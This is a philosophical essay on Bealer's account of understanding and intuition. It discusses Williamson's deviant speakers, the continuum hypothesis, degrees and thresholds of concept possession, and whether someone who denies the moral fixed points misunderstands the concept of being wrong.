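Boghossian and Williamson continued to argue about understanding, intuition and a priori knowledge, and collected their exchanges in *Debating the A Priori* (2020). In *Understanding and Philosophical Methodology* (2012), Magdalena and Brendan Balcerak Jackson argued that Williamson's arguments fail, and that people can, in a clear sense, learn the answers to many philosophical questions purely from understanding. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* accepts that Williamson's argument is devastating for strict links, the view that understanding and assent necessarily go together, but treats this view as only one way of developing the idea that understanding consists in knowledge.

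### What Bealer can concede

Bealer's definition concerns only what people who understand a sentence could stably settle in good enough conditions, and he never claimed that they must assent to the sentence. He could therefore agree with Williamson that Peter and Stephen fully understand "every". Peter's theory leads him to reject the claim that every vixen is a vixen, but the claim may still seem true to him, as the naive truth principle still seems true to Bealer.

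The completeness clause covers only property-identities, and "Every vixen is a vixen" is not one. But the disagreement about "every" does involve an identity. Peter denies that "every" expresses the relation that holds between two properties when nothing has the first without the second. If it does express that relation, then by completeness someone in his situation could come to see this. Peter's belief about foxes would play no part, because only intuitions count as evidence in Bealer's process, and nobody can tell by intuition whether there are foxes.

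Peter could make progress by considering more cases. The childless man's remark about his children supports Peter's view, but other examples count against it. A landowner who announces that every trespasser will pay a fine may be telling the truth even if the announcement keeps everyone away. Mathematicians sometimes show that a conjecture has no counterexamples by proving that every counterexample must be even and that every counterexample must be odd. On Peter's view, if they succeed, neither "Every counterexample is even" nor "Every counterexample is odd" is true, although both were steps in the proof.

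Stephen would find the question harder, but he too could think about examples. It seems true even of a borderline ancestor that if it was a vixen, then it was a vixen. Some philosophers agree with Stephen that vague sentences can lack a truth value but keep this intuition. They count a sentence as true if it would be true wherever we reasonably drew the line between vixens and other animals. "Every vixen is a vixen" is true by this standard. So Stephen could change his mind about the sentence and still believe that some sentences are neither true nor false.

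### What the concession costs

Bealer's escape relies on distinguishing intuitions from judgments, but Williamson holds that so-called intuitions are just judgments or dispositions to judge. If he is right, and Peter neither judges that every vixen is a vixen nor is disposed to, then Peter has no intuition for Bealer to appeal to. Bealer can point again to the naive truth principle, but Williamson could describe a different Peter, to whom the sentence seemed true when he was a student but no longer does after thirty years of defending his theory. Bealer would then have to say either that the theory had caused a local misunderstanding, as he said of Carnap, or that Peter was not thinking well enough.

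The question is also elementary, which is awkward for Bealer because he trusted ordinary thinkers most on elementary questions. Peter and Stephen are intelligent, attentive experts who have thought about it for years, and they still get it wrong. Bealer might reply that their intuitions are sound and only their theories are wrong, but in his own account, the theory that a thinker builds from their intuitions is what is tied to the truth.

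Some defenders of the assent link might restrict it to ideal thinkers. Williamson answered that a link that does not apply to most human beings would be "of limited epistemological interest". If only superhuman beings always accept "Every vixen is a vixen" when they understand it, we cannot dismiss a human being as incompetent for rejecting it. This is not a serious problem for Bealer's definition, which he did not design to exclude people from debates. But he also wanted to explain why *our* intuitions are evidence, so he has to say that we are close enough to ideal thinkers for the explanation to apply to us.

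McGee poses a different problem for Bealer, because he rejected modus ponens because of intuitions about a concrete case, not to save a theory. Bealer trusted such intuitions more than intuitions about general principles, and most people who read McGee's election example share McGee's intuitions. Modus ponens seems valid to them and the two premises seem reasonable, but the conclusion does not. Bealer could treat this, like the Liar paradox, as a conflict that better thinking might resolve. If a thinker who determinately understood "if" stably concluded that McGee was right, McGee would be right by the correctness clause.

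### An ideal Peter

To refute Bealer, Williamson would have to show that no natural way of understanding "every" has the properties Bealer lists. For example, he could argue that however well thinkers understood the word, some would still reach Peter's conclusion, or no conclusion, at every higher level of intelligence, attention and memory. A fluent expert who rejects a logical truth would not be enough. Williamson also could not find someone who understands "every" determinately and is stably wrong about it, because Bealer's definition rules out such a person. Nor is it enough to stipulate that nobody could change Peter's mind, since Peter might just be stubborn, and another thinker in the same epistemic situation might not be.

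Williamson holds that beliefs are accepted or rejected together, which gives him some reason to think that an ideal Peter is possible. A more intelligent Peter could defend his theory more skilfully, adjusting other beliefs to explain away the trespassers and the mathematical proof. Bealer thought that only a lack of understanding could explain why such a thinker still lacked the right intuitions, but Williamson could answer that holding a theory can explain it too. Bealer would reply that his process favours the simplest theory of all the thinker's intuitions, not whichever theory a clever person can defend. It is reasonable to expect that all such thinkers would eventually agree, but Bealer did not prove this, and the examples of Peter and Stephen do not disprove it.

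Williamson's question about the basis of knowledge is harder for Bealer to answer, and it arises even if an ideal Peter is impossible. Suppose two people understand "every" determinately, but only the more intelligent one sees that every vixen is a vixen. Here intelligence makes the difference. Bealer can point out that understanding makes the difference in other pairs, such as Burge's patient and an equally intelligent person who fully understands the concept of arthritis. Understanding and good thinking both seem necessary, and Bealer's definition mentions both.

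But then Williamson can ask what makes this kind of knowledge special, since counting apples also requires understanding and certain abilities. Bealer's best answer is that intelligence, attention and memory improve a person's thinking about every subject, whereas eyesight supplies information about particular things. This answer may not work for logic. Peter is intelligent, attentive and well informed about rival theories of "every", so he may lack something more specific, such as good judgment about logic. If Bealer added this to his list of cognitive conditions, he would be assuming part of what he wanted to explain, because good judgment about logic largely consists in getting logical questions right.

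## The continuum hypothesis, degrees of possession and the threshold

Peter and Stephen are wrong about a question that most people find easy. The continuum hypothesis is much harder. Mathematicians have worked on it since 1878 without agreeing on an answer, and Bealer used it to illustrate what he would say if no thinker, however intelligent, could ever settle it.

The hypothesis is about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, than whole numbers. Given any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, with one for each whole number, we can describe a decimal that differs from the first number in its first decimal place, from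 the second in its second decimal place, and so on. (We avoid the digits 0 and 9, because 0.4999... and 0.5 are the same number.) This decimal is not on the list, so no such list includes every real number between 0 and 1.

Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. This means we can pair off every infinite set of real numbers either with the whole numbers, as we can with the fractions, or with all the real numbers, as we can with the numbers between 0 and 1. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀, the next size up is ℵ₁, and the set of real numbers has size 2^ℵ₀, so the hypothesis is that 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁.

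Mathematicians can derive nearly all of modern mathematics from a short list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can refute the continuum hypothesis from these axioms, assuming that they are consistent. He described a collection of sets, constructed in stages by explicit definitions, in which both the axioms and the hypothesis are true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove the hypothesis from the axioms either. His method, *forcing*, starts with a collection of sets that satisfies the axioms and adds new real numbers to it. He added enough of them to make the hypothesis false while keeping the axioms true.

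### If nobody could ever answer it

Despite these results, thought may still be able to answer the question. The axioms capture only some of what seems true about sets, and a thinker who goes through Bealer's process can have new intuitions and adopt new axioms. In a paper that Bealer cites, Gödel suggested that a deeper understanding of the concept of a set would lead mathematicians to recognize further axioms, and he suspected that the hypothesis was false. The best-known candidates for new axioms imply that certain enormous sets exist. In the 1960s Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that axioms of this kind leave the hypothesis open, so Gödel's approach now depends on finding axioms of some other kind.

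In Bealer's theory, "a deeper understanding" could mean either of two things. Set theorists may already understand the concept fully, and so possess it determinately, but not have thought about it well enough. Or their concept may have a gap that the new axioms would fill, like that of the person who does not know whether a contract must be in writing. In that case they don't possess the concept determinately.

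Bealer considered what would follow if Gödel's hope could not come true even in principle. He concluded that nobody would completely possess the concept of being a set, or perhaps the concept of set-membership. He put this briefly, but we can reconstruct the reasoning from his definition:

1. We can express the hypothesis as a property-identity: being an infinite set of real numbers is the same property as being a set of real numbers that we can pair off with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers.
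2. Mathematical concepts do not depend on the environment, so the stronger version of completeness applies. Anyone who determinately understands this identity could stably settle it if it is true, and could stably settle its denial if it is false.
3. We are supposing that nobody could do either. So if the hypothesis is true or false, nobody determinately understands it.
4. A person understands a proposition if they know its logical structure and understand all the concepts in it.
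5. Set theorists know the logical structure of the hypothesis. So there is some concept in it that they do not completely understand.

Bealer wrote that perhaps our understanding is "always dancing around a cloud of relevant concepts" and never settles on one of them. He thought this would be disturbing but not intolerable.

The third step leaves open another possibility. Bealer allowed that some propositions may be neither true nor false, for example at the boundary between two colours, and that a thinker's best theory might conclude that a question has no definite answer. If that conclusion were stable, the thinker could still understand the question completely. Understanding would be incomplete only if no verdict were ever stable, including the verdict that there is no definite answer.

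We could hardly find out that this was so. *From geometry to geology* (2016) reports that fifty years of forcing had produced a great variety of collections of sets that satisfy the axioms, and that set theorists had accepted none of them as the right one. But this is evidence about human beings, while the definition covers every possible thinker.

### One concept of set or many

In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), Joel David Hamkins argued that there are many concepts of set, not just one, and that each has its own universe of sets. He thinks the continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), he compared the hypothesis to a light switch, because set theorists can turn it on or off by using forcing to move to a larger universe. He counts the question as settled, since set theorists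 know in great detail how the hypothesis behaves across the universes.

Hamkins also thought that Gödel's hope would fail. The "dream solution" is to find a principle that seems obviously true of sets and then prove that it decides the hypothesis. Hamkins expected that set theorists would stop finding the principle obvious once they saw the proof, because they have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis has the opposite truth value. This is plausible for set theorists with their present training, but less so for all possible thinkers, some of whom might conclude that the principle was true and that the other universes left out some of the sets.

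If Hamkins is right, someone who asks whether the continuum hypothesis is true has not asked a definite question, and Bealer's "cloud" consists of concepts that are all equally good. This would explain why set theorists cannot agree, but it would not show that any of them completely possesses one of the concepts. By completeness, anyone who completely possessed one could stably settle whether the hypothesis was true in the corresponding universe. Yet forcing gives us pairs of universes that satisfy the same standard axioms, with the hypothesis true in one and false in the other, and it is hard to see how a set theorist could use intuition to work out which of them her concept describes.

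### Falling short of complete possession

Whatever set theorists lack, they understand sets much better than other people do and have proved thousands of theorems about them. Bealer could accept this because he held that determinateness might come in degrees. He said that his definition describes only complete possession, and that readers who disagree with it may be thinking of people who possess a concept less than completely.

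This makes the definition easier to defend but less useful. A defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the thinker in it possesses the concept only in part. The definition guarantees nothing about people who possess a concept only in part, and for some concepts that may be everyone. Bealer did not say how to measure degrees of possession, or whether a person who almost completely possesses a concept has nearly all the benefits of complete possession.

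Bealer also left open how much misunderstanding would prevent a person from understanding something determinately. Since a person understands a proposition only if they understand every concept in it, any misunderstanding he allows must concern concepts outside the proposition. The woman with the word "multigon" could perhaps be confused about spheres and still determinately understand that being a multigon is being a closed plane figure with straight sides. Bealer held that there is a fact about how much misunderstanding is too much, even if we never learn how to determine it.

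We can define determinate possession without knowing the threshold, just as an engineer can define an overloaded bridge as one that carries more than it can bear, without knowing how much that is. But a lorry driver who wants to cross needs the figure, or at least a good reason to think that the lorry is well below it. Similarly, people who want to know whether to trust their intuitions need to know the threshold, or at least have a good reason to think that they are well above it.

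### Three blanks and three mistakes

Suppose we give two people, Omar and Nadia, a test of the concept of knowledge. It has twenty questions, each about whether somebody in a story knows something. Fifteen are elementary, such as whether a person who guesses the roll of a die knows how it will land. Philosophers dispute the other five, such as whether the traveller who passes the disguised poodles knows there is a sheep in the pasture, or whether the holder of a lottery ticket can know before the draw that it will lose. We stipulate that each question has a right answer.

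Omar and Nadia both answer all the elementary questions and two of the disputed ones correctly. On the other three disputed questions, no answer seems true to Omar, while the wrong answer seems true to Nadia.

| | Omar | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary questions (15) | 15 right | 15 right |
| Disputed questions (5) | 2 right, 3 blank | 2 right, 3 wrong |
| Right answers out of all 20 | 85% | 85% |
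| Right answers out of those given | 100% | 85% |
| Right answers out of those given to disputed questions | 100% | 40% |

Nadia and Omar are both right about 85 per cent of the questions, but whenever something seems true to Omar, it is true. When philosophers dispute a case, Nadia's overall record matters less than her record on disputed cases, which is two out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

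For Bealer, full understanding improves both the quantity and the quality of a person's possible intuitions. Omar falls short in quantity and Nadia in quality, so there may be no single scale for degrees of possession. Suppose a third person, Lena, has 19 right and 1 wrong. If we subtract *k* points for each mistake, Lena scores 19 − *k* and Omar scores 17. Lena is ahead if *k* is less than 2, and Omar if it is more than 2. The concept of knowledge doesn't determine what *k* should be.

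Percentages also depend on which questions we include. If we added a thousand elementary questions and Nadia got them all right, she would have 1,017 out of 1,020, or 99.7 per cent, without understanding the disputed cases any better. We can still say that one person understands a concept better than another if the first person's errors and gaps are only some of the second's. By this standard, Nadia could improve by correcting one mistake, but neither Lena nor Omar understands the concept better than the other.

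Omar knows which questions he can't answer, but nothing in Nadia's experience distinguishes her three mistakes from her seventeen right answers. An examiner would not find them either, because an examiner can mark only the elementary questions without taking sides, and she got all of those right. If she refused to answer any disputed question, she would have fifteen right and five blank, losing two right answers along with the three wrong ones. She can't match Omar's record because she doesn't know which three answers to withdraw.

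The test also measures only what seems true to Omar and Nadia now, so we can't tell from Nadia's score whether her mistakes would disappear if her thinking improved. If they would, she may already possess the concept determinately. If they would survive every improvement, she misunderstands it.

### Mastery and the core of a concept

Mark Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, writes that Burge has convinced most philosophers that people can think with concepts they have not mastered. Gabriel Rabin (2013), in *Mind, Modality, and Meaning*, asked what mastering a concept adds to possessing it. His distinction is close to Bealer's between nominal and determinate possession. Many people possess the concepts of dark matter and a hedge fund without having mastered them. But ordinary people master concepts all the time. Someone can master the concept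 of water, for instance, without knowing that water is H₂O.

Rabin accepted that understanding comes in degrees. We could rank people from those who barely possess a concept to those who know every truth involving it. A sceptic about mastery will claim that no point on this ranking is especially important, or that we say a person "fully understands" a concept just when they know what everyone else knows about it.

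To answer the sceptic, Rabin considered two truths that are common knowledge: all bachelors are male, and no bachelors live on Mars. Someone who accepts only the first understands the concept of a bachelor much better than someone who accepts only the second. Rabin concluded that some truths belong to the *core* of a concept, and that mastery consists in a suitable grip on the core.

The comparison convincingly shows that some mistakes matter more than others, so counting right answers is a poor measure of understanding. But it doesn't show where the core of a concept ends, and philosophers dispute this for the concept of knowledge. If the verdict about the traveller belongs to the core, Nadia may not have mastered the concept. Otherwise, she may have mastered it and still be wrong.

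Rabin also gave the example of Malik, who accepts everything in the core of the concept of a bachelor but thinks it is also part of the concept that bachelors always wear baseball caps and drink the blood of cats. Malik has no gaps, but his errors mean he hasn't mastered the concept. So Rabin required a person who has mastered a concept to treat *all and only* its core as governing its use.

This grip need not include belief, and Rabin used that point against theories like Bealer's, on which mastery depends on intuitions. His character Agnes learned an old slur for Germans that implies they are cruel, and at first reasoned accordingly. After living among Germans she no longer finds it intuitive that they are cruel, but she understands the slur as well as before. This is a good objection to the simple view that a person must find the core truths intuitive. It is weaker against Bealer, who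 could ask Agnes whether being what the slur describes is the same property as being German and cruel. She may find that it is, but deny that the slur fits the Germans she knows.

### Possession without degrees

Colin McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, denied that possessing a concept comes in degrees. He was criticizing Fodor's view that having a concept is just being able to think about the things it applies to as such. McGinn objected that a person with a splitting headache may be unable to think about prime numbers and still have the concept, much as a paralysed person has legs but cannot walk. He held that people can become better at thinking but not at possessing concepts, and that someone who thinks only about football possesses their concepts as fully as a brilliant polymath does.

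Although McGinn doesn't attribute the claim to him, Fodor's own account also seems to leave little room for degrees, since a person either can think about prime numbers as such or can't. Bealer could agree with both of them about nominal possession, the sense in which Omar and Nadia both plainly possess the concept of knowledge.

The disagreement is about how to describe what Nadia lacks. Someone who thinks that possession is all or nothing, and that understanding a concept doesn't come in degrees either, will say that she has the concept and some false beliefs about knowledge. They don't need a threshold, because there is nothing to measure except how much people know. But they cannot explain why anyone's intuitions are reliable by saying that the person possesses the concept, because Nadia possesses it as much as anyone does. Bealer's explanation requires a kind of possession that some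 people have and others lack.

### Where the threshold could be

If understanding is to be a reason for trusting intuitions, somebody has to say how much of it is enough. Suppose that Omar's and Nadia's answers would stay the same however well they thought, and that the verdicts on the disputed cases are outside the core. Three possible thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | Omar | Nadia | What it guarantees |
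|---|---|---|---|
| Complete possession | fails | fails | All stable verdicts are right, and true property-identities, or counterparts of them, are within reach |
| Ordinary mastery | passes | passes | The person recognizes the core, though they may reject some of it |
| Reliability on elementary cases | passes | passes | Most answers to elementary questions are right |

Bealer used "understanding a concept" as an ordinary name for complete possession. If that were exactly right, and no stable answer to the continuum hypothesis were possible, then no set theorist would understand what a set is in the ordinary sense, which is hard to believe. But he said that if the phrase fits his notion badly, we should judge his definition by the notion. Rabin's mastery is closer to what people usually mean by "understanding".

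Ordinary mastery of a concept guarantees little about the truth of a person's judgments, even about the concept's central principles. Rabin counts a distinguished logician who rejects modus ponens as a master of "if", because the logician knows that the rule is central to the concept. We can check whether someone is reliable on elementary cases, and that reliability guarantees more about those cases but nothing about disputed ones.

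Modal reliabilism, Bealer's account of why intuitions are evidence, requires only that the theory a good thinker builds be right about whether *most* of their intuitions are true. A thinker with Nadia's record could meet that standard overall, but her mistakes would still be concentrated in the questions philosophers argue about.

A fourth threshold would require only that a person's stable verdicts contain no errors, however many gaps there were. Omar would pass and Nadia would not. This is Bealer's correctness condition without completeness, and it would justify trusting whatever stably seemed true to a person who met it. But a person can't tell from their own experience whether they meet it. Omar can infer from his blanks that his understanding may be incomplete, but not that his other answers are right. Nadia has no blanks, but a thinker who understood the concept of knowledge completely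 and had thought about it well enough would have none either, so she can't tell from their absence whether her answers are right.

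## A person who sees nothing wrong in killing for fun

Nadia answered every elementary question about knowledge correctly and went wrong only where philosophers disagree. Martin, who is also invented, gets an elementary moral question wrong. He speaks fluent English and agrees with his neighbours that things such as theft, fraud and drunk driving are wrong. He feels guilty when he lies to a friend, and he blames people who cheat. But he denies that killing people for recreation is even somewhat wrong. He knows that the victims suffer and that their families grieve, and he has no wish to kill anyone himself.

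Perhaps Martin does not fully understand the concept of being wrong, just as Burge's patient did not fully understand the concept of arthritis. Or perhaps he understands it as well as anyone and has made a terrible moral mistake. Bealer's theory should help us decide, because Bealer listed goodness among the concepts that some thinker could possess determinately.

We first have to check that Martin means what he seems to mean. He might think that an act is wrong only if it breaks an agreement, and that people have never agreed not to hunt each other. If he added that such killing is monstrous and that everyone has overwhelming reason not to do it, then by Chalmers's test for verbal disputes he would disagree with us only about the word "wrong". So suppose he denies this too, and thinks that someone who enjoys killing has no reason to stop, apart from the danger of prison, and nothing to feel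 guilty about.

### The moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argued that some moral claims mark the boundaries of morality itself. A set of rules that leaves out too many of them may be a code of manners or a plan for getting rich, but it is not a moral system. Their examples include these:

- It is wrong to kill a person for recreation.
- It is wrong to humiliate people just because one enjoys it.
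- It is wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on merely because keeping it is inconvenient.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.

"Wrong" here means wrong *pro tanto*. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if something about it counts against it morally, even if something else counts more strongly in its favour. Martin denies that killing for recreation is wrong even in this weak sense.

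The claims are about beings like us, who are mortal, feel pain and can make friends, in a world with laws of nature roughly like ours. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagined a world where people regenerate shortly after being killed, and allowed that killing might not be wrong there. If Martin believed something like this about his own world, his denial would tell us little about his grasp of the concept, but he has no such belief.

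On their view, as on Bealer's, concepts do not depend on minds, and propositions are made of them. They added that each concept has an *essence*, which makes it the concept it is. Let K(*x*) mean that *x* is a killing of a person for recreation, and W(*x*) that *x* is wrong. It is a conceptual truth that such killing is wrong if the following holds because of the essence of the concept of being wrong, with □ restricted to worlds like ours:

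□ ∀*x* ( K(*x*) → W(*x*) )

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau gave four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth: it is necessarily true if it is true at all, it helps to determine what the subject under discussion is, people who are competent with its concepts find its denial bewildering, and people can know it just by adequately understanding those concepts. These signs are not proof, and a conceptual truth need not be obvious. One of their examples, that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, was far from evident before 1963. Philosophers dispute whether substantive moral truths can be conceptual truths, but Martin is a puzzle for both sides.

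Cuneo and Shafer-Landau replied that the essence of wrongness could involve something about human beings through a chain of concepts, though this may seem odd for so general a concept. The concept of being wrong applies only to what rational agents do. Rational agents can form intentions and act on them, ordinary human beings are agents of this kind, and ordinary human beings are mortal and feel pain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offered the chain only as an illustration, and admitted that it does not establish any fixed point. It connects wrongness to the beings who can do wrong, but not to any particular wrong act. Martin could accept every link and still deny that killing for fun is wrong.

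### What he might lack

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau concluded that a nihilist who denies all the fixed points has a *conceptual deficiency*, which could take any of four forms. This table adapts these forms to Martin and adds the nearest description in Bealer's terms.

| Form of deficiency | What it would be in Martin | In Bealer's terms |
|---|---|---|
| He lacks the concept | His word "wrong" expresses something else | No possession, not even nominal |
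| He grasps it inadequately | He fails to see that it applies to a central case | Incomplete understanding |
| He has a confused grasp of it | He thinks that people can wrong only members of their own group | Misunderstanding |
| He does not acknowledge what it plainly implies | Killing for fun seems wrong to him, but a clever argument has persuaded him that it is not | Possibly full understanding, with a belief that conflicts with an intuition |

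A person with the fourth form is not confused, and may apply the concept correctly everywhere else. Bealer could still count this person as having determinate possession, since he accepted that people can have intuitions they do not believe. So when Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call someone conceptually deficient, they may mean only that the person refuses to accept something that should be obvious.

They would probably say that Martin has a conceptual fault as well as a moral one. They said this of immoralists, who morally praise what the rest of us condemn, but did not claim that the conceptual fault is more basic. They hold that someone who rejects only some of the fixed points is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, while someone who rejects a large number is not thinking about morality at all. They did not say how large that number is. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*,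 requires a moral system to include "almost all" of certain fixed points, so a system with Martin's single exception could still be a moral one. Neither rule settles whether Martin understands morality well enough for us to trust his intuitions about other moral questions.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also held that full competence includes a disposition to affirm the fixed points sincerely when thinking about them. This requirement is close to the link between understanding and assent that Williamson attacked with his deviant speakers. It also makes disagreement about the fixed points among fully competent people impossible by definition, so the absence of such disagreement cannot support the theory. Their observation that nearly all cultures have accepted the fixed points is better evidence, because it does not exclude people who disagree.

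### From understanding to moral knowledge

Moral facts do not seem to cause anything, so it can be hard to see how people could know them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau compared the fixed points with the principle that whatever is actual is possible. We know this principle because we understand the concepts of actuality and possibility, and nobody thinks it has to affect our brains first. They thought we know the fixed points in the same way. They were willing to adopt whatever account of conceptual knowledge turns out to be best, and Bealer's definition is a natural candidate.

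The definition guarantees less about the fixed points than Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might want. Its correctness clause covers every proposition a person understands, so if killing for fun is wrong, nobody who determinately understands the claim that it is not wrong could reach a stable verdict that the claim is true. But the completeness clause, which would ensure that a thinker reaches an answer, covers only property-identities, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau stressed that the fixed points are not identities. So even if Martin understood the concept determinately, it would not directly follow that he would ever see that killing for fun is wrong.

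Particular cases can still help to test identities, as triangles did for "multigon". To test whether being wrong is the same property as causing great pain, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggested asking whether an act could cause great pain without being wrong. A dentist who works carefully without anaesthetic in an emergency seems to show that it could. Killers who never agreed to anything raise a similar problem for the view that being wrong is the same as breaking an agreement. One verdict was enough for "multigon" because there were only two candidates, but there is no limit to the number of candidates for being wrong.

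Michael Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) also tries to explain moral knowledge by our grasp of moral concepts. Huemer thought that adequately grasping a property such as wrongness tends to give people true intuitions about it. Like Bealer, he thought that intuitions are seemings, and *Moral Intuition* cites both philosophers together for this view.

Bealer and Huemer disagreed about why intuitions are evidence. Bealer held that intuition as a source has a necessary tie to the truth. Huemer held that people may believe that things are as they seem unless they have grounds for doubt. If killing for fun really seems innocent to Martin, this principle gives him some justification for believing that it is. Huemer could reply that Martin has ample grounds for doubt, because nearly everyone else finds the idea horrifying. Huemer also gave no definition of adequate grasp comparable to Bealer's,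 so it is harder for him to show that "adequate" means more than "good enough to produce true intuitions".

John Bengson joined Cuneo and Shafer-Landau in a different defence of moral intuitions, *Trusting Moral Intuitions* (2020), which appealed mainly to society rather than to understanding. They later summarized this defence in *Socially conscious moral intuitionism* (2023), arguing that moral intuitions are trustworthy because they come from a cognitive practice that has social elements and is in good working order. Such a practice is well established and second nature to its participants. It has methods for finding errors, its results fit together and agree with those of other good practices, and it helps people to achieve things, such as lasting relationships. Reflecting on moral concepts is only one of its methods for finding errors. Others include considering people whom the community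 regards as morally exemplary, and trying out different ways of living.

Backes, Eklund and Michaelson, in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, objected that a practice could meet these conditions without leading to the truth. Astrologers also have exemplary figures to study, but studying them does not improve their predictions. A moral outlook as cruel as that of the rulers in Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* could be perfectly consistent. They also doubted that the social conditions matter. If Albert has a reliable way of identifying strains of a virus, his method is just as trustworthy even if only his laboratory uses it and everyone there has to follow a checklist. Bengson and colleagues replied that social factors do add to a practice's credentials.

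Bealer would object similarly, because he had already rejected the idea that a settled and coherent practice is enough to make something evidence. An account based on a social practice implies that Martin is out of step with a practice that works well. That is a reason for him to reconsider, but the account gives us no reason to think that he misunderstands anything.

### Competent by every other measure

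In conversation, Martin seems as competent with the word "wrong" as anyone else. Philosophers have raised this kind of objection on behalf of *error theorists*, who think that moral judgments aim to describe moral facts but that there are no such facts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau report that two of David Copp's arguments against treating the fixed points as conceptual truths rest on the claim that denying them is not incoherent, and reply that they never said it was. The law that no contradiction is true could be a conceptual truth even if someone comes to doubt it after learning about the Liar paradox.

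This is a fair reply, but if a person can coherently deny a fixed point, Martin's denial alone does not show whether he misunderstands the concept or is simply wrong about killing.

Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, argued that error theorists need not be deficient at all. They imagined a Christian who thinks that no faith counts as Christianity unless it includes the claim that God rewards benevolence. Even if this is right, the concepts involved do not make the claim true, because God may not exist. They guarantee at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of being wrong guarantees at most this:

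If anything is wrong, it is wrong to kill a person for recreation.

An error theorist can accept this sentence, because they think that nothing is wrong.

Martin cannot defend himself in this way, because he believes that theft is wrong. If theft is wrong, then something is wrong, and the sentence implies that killing for recreation is wrong too. If the sentence is a conceptual truth, an error theorist who denies that anything is wrong may understand the concept better than Martin, who agrees with the rest of us about nearly everything.

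Evers and Streumer considered the reply that "unmarried men are bachelors" states a conceptual truth without the qualification "*if anything is a bachelor*", so claims about wrongness should not need such a qualification either. They answered that being a bachelor requires nothing more of the world than being an unmarried man, whereas an act can be wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that there is nothing more to wrongness than acts to which the concept applies, such as killings for fun. But then they would need to explain why our concept of being wrong has any advantage over its rivals.

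### Which concept the word expresses

Evers and Streumer illustrate this problem with an *anti-moralist*, whose concept "wrong-anti" has the same role in his life as our concept "wrong" has in ours. He tends to avoid what he judges wrong-anti, and blames people who do it. But he takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to *stop* people from killing for recreation. If we tell him he should use our concept, he will answer that we "should-anti" use his. Many philosophers who believe in moral facts would say that some acts really are wrong and none are wrong-anti. People who think an act's wrongness requires only a concept and some ordinary facts cannot say this.

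There could also be a concept that differs from ours only by making an exception for recreational killing. If Martin's word expresses that concept, he may understand it perfectly, and his verdict is true of it. The same problem arose when Jonas said that triangles are not multigons, but it is harder to accept here because both Martin and we think that he is contradicting us.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested Richard Boyd's suggestion that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates how people use it, much as samples of H₂O regulate our use of "water". They imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "right" and "wrong" as we do to evaluate acts and decide what to do. Suppose that the property that regulates our use of "right" is having the best consequences, while the property that regulates theirs has to do with duties. Someone here might say that it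 is right for a doctor to secretly kill one visitor to save five patients, and someone there might say that it is not. On Boyd's account, the two words refer to different properties, so the two speakers are talking past each other, as they would be if they argued about whether XYZ is water. Horgan and Timmons thought that the two speakers clearly do disagree.

Many people share this judgment, and it is a reason to doubt that causes alone determine what "right" and "wrong" refer to. It also counts against saying that Martin has a private concept, because his disagreement with us seems just as real.

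In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggested that moral words do refer to kinds, but that these kinds matter because of their normative significance and not because they explain what happens. On this proposal, moral theory discovers what the kinds are, as chemistry discovers what water is. People on the two planets could then be talking about the same thing. But we would need moral theory to find out what Martin's word refers to, and one of the questions moral theory has to answer is whether killing for fun is wrong.

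Cuneo and Shafer-Landau face a related difficulty because they distinguish what concepts are from what explains how concepts refer, and mainly discuss what concepts are. If they are right about the fixed points, we know the boundaries of our concept, but not why "wrong" expresses a concept with those boundaries. *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought* (Werner 2020) discusses this *metasemantic* challenge to non-naturalists, who believe that there are moral truths that natural facts alone do not make true.

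Bealer classed "good" as semantically stable. This does not settle whether people on Moral Twin Earth share our concept, because their moral opinions differ from ours and so their epistemic situation does too. If they do share it, and our verdict about the doctor and theirs are both stable, then by the correctness clause we cannot both possess the concept determinately, and we cannot tell from the story who doesn't.

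### Nobody to ask

David Merli's *Possessing moral concepts* (2009) is about what it takes to have a moral concept. Applying the concept to the right things is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it. If pleasure were the only good thing, the concept of pleasure would apply to everything good, but it would still not be the concept of goodness. And if people had to be right about what is good to have the concept of goodness, nobody could be mistaken about what is good.

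The concept's role in a person's life seems more important. People who judge that an act is wrong usually feel some pressure to avoid it, and feel guilty if they do it anyway. These feelings cannot be strictly required, because someone who is severely depressed may know that an act is wrong and feel nothing. Martin feels guilty about his lies and blames people who cheat, so it is reasonable to conclude that he has the concept at least nominally. If this role is enough for having the concept, the anti-moralist has our concept too, and is badly mistaken about which acts are wrong.

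This still leaves open whether Martin possesses the concept determinately. The woman with the word "multigon" needed no experts to have the right intuition about triangles, so her case looks like a promising model for ethics, where people cannot agree on who the experts are. Burge's patient could ask a doctor about arthritis, but if Martin wanted advice, some friends would send him to a priest and others to a philosopher.

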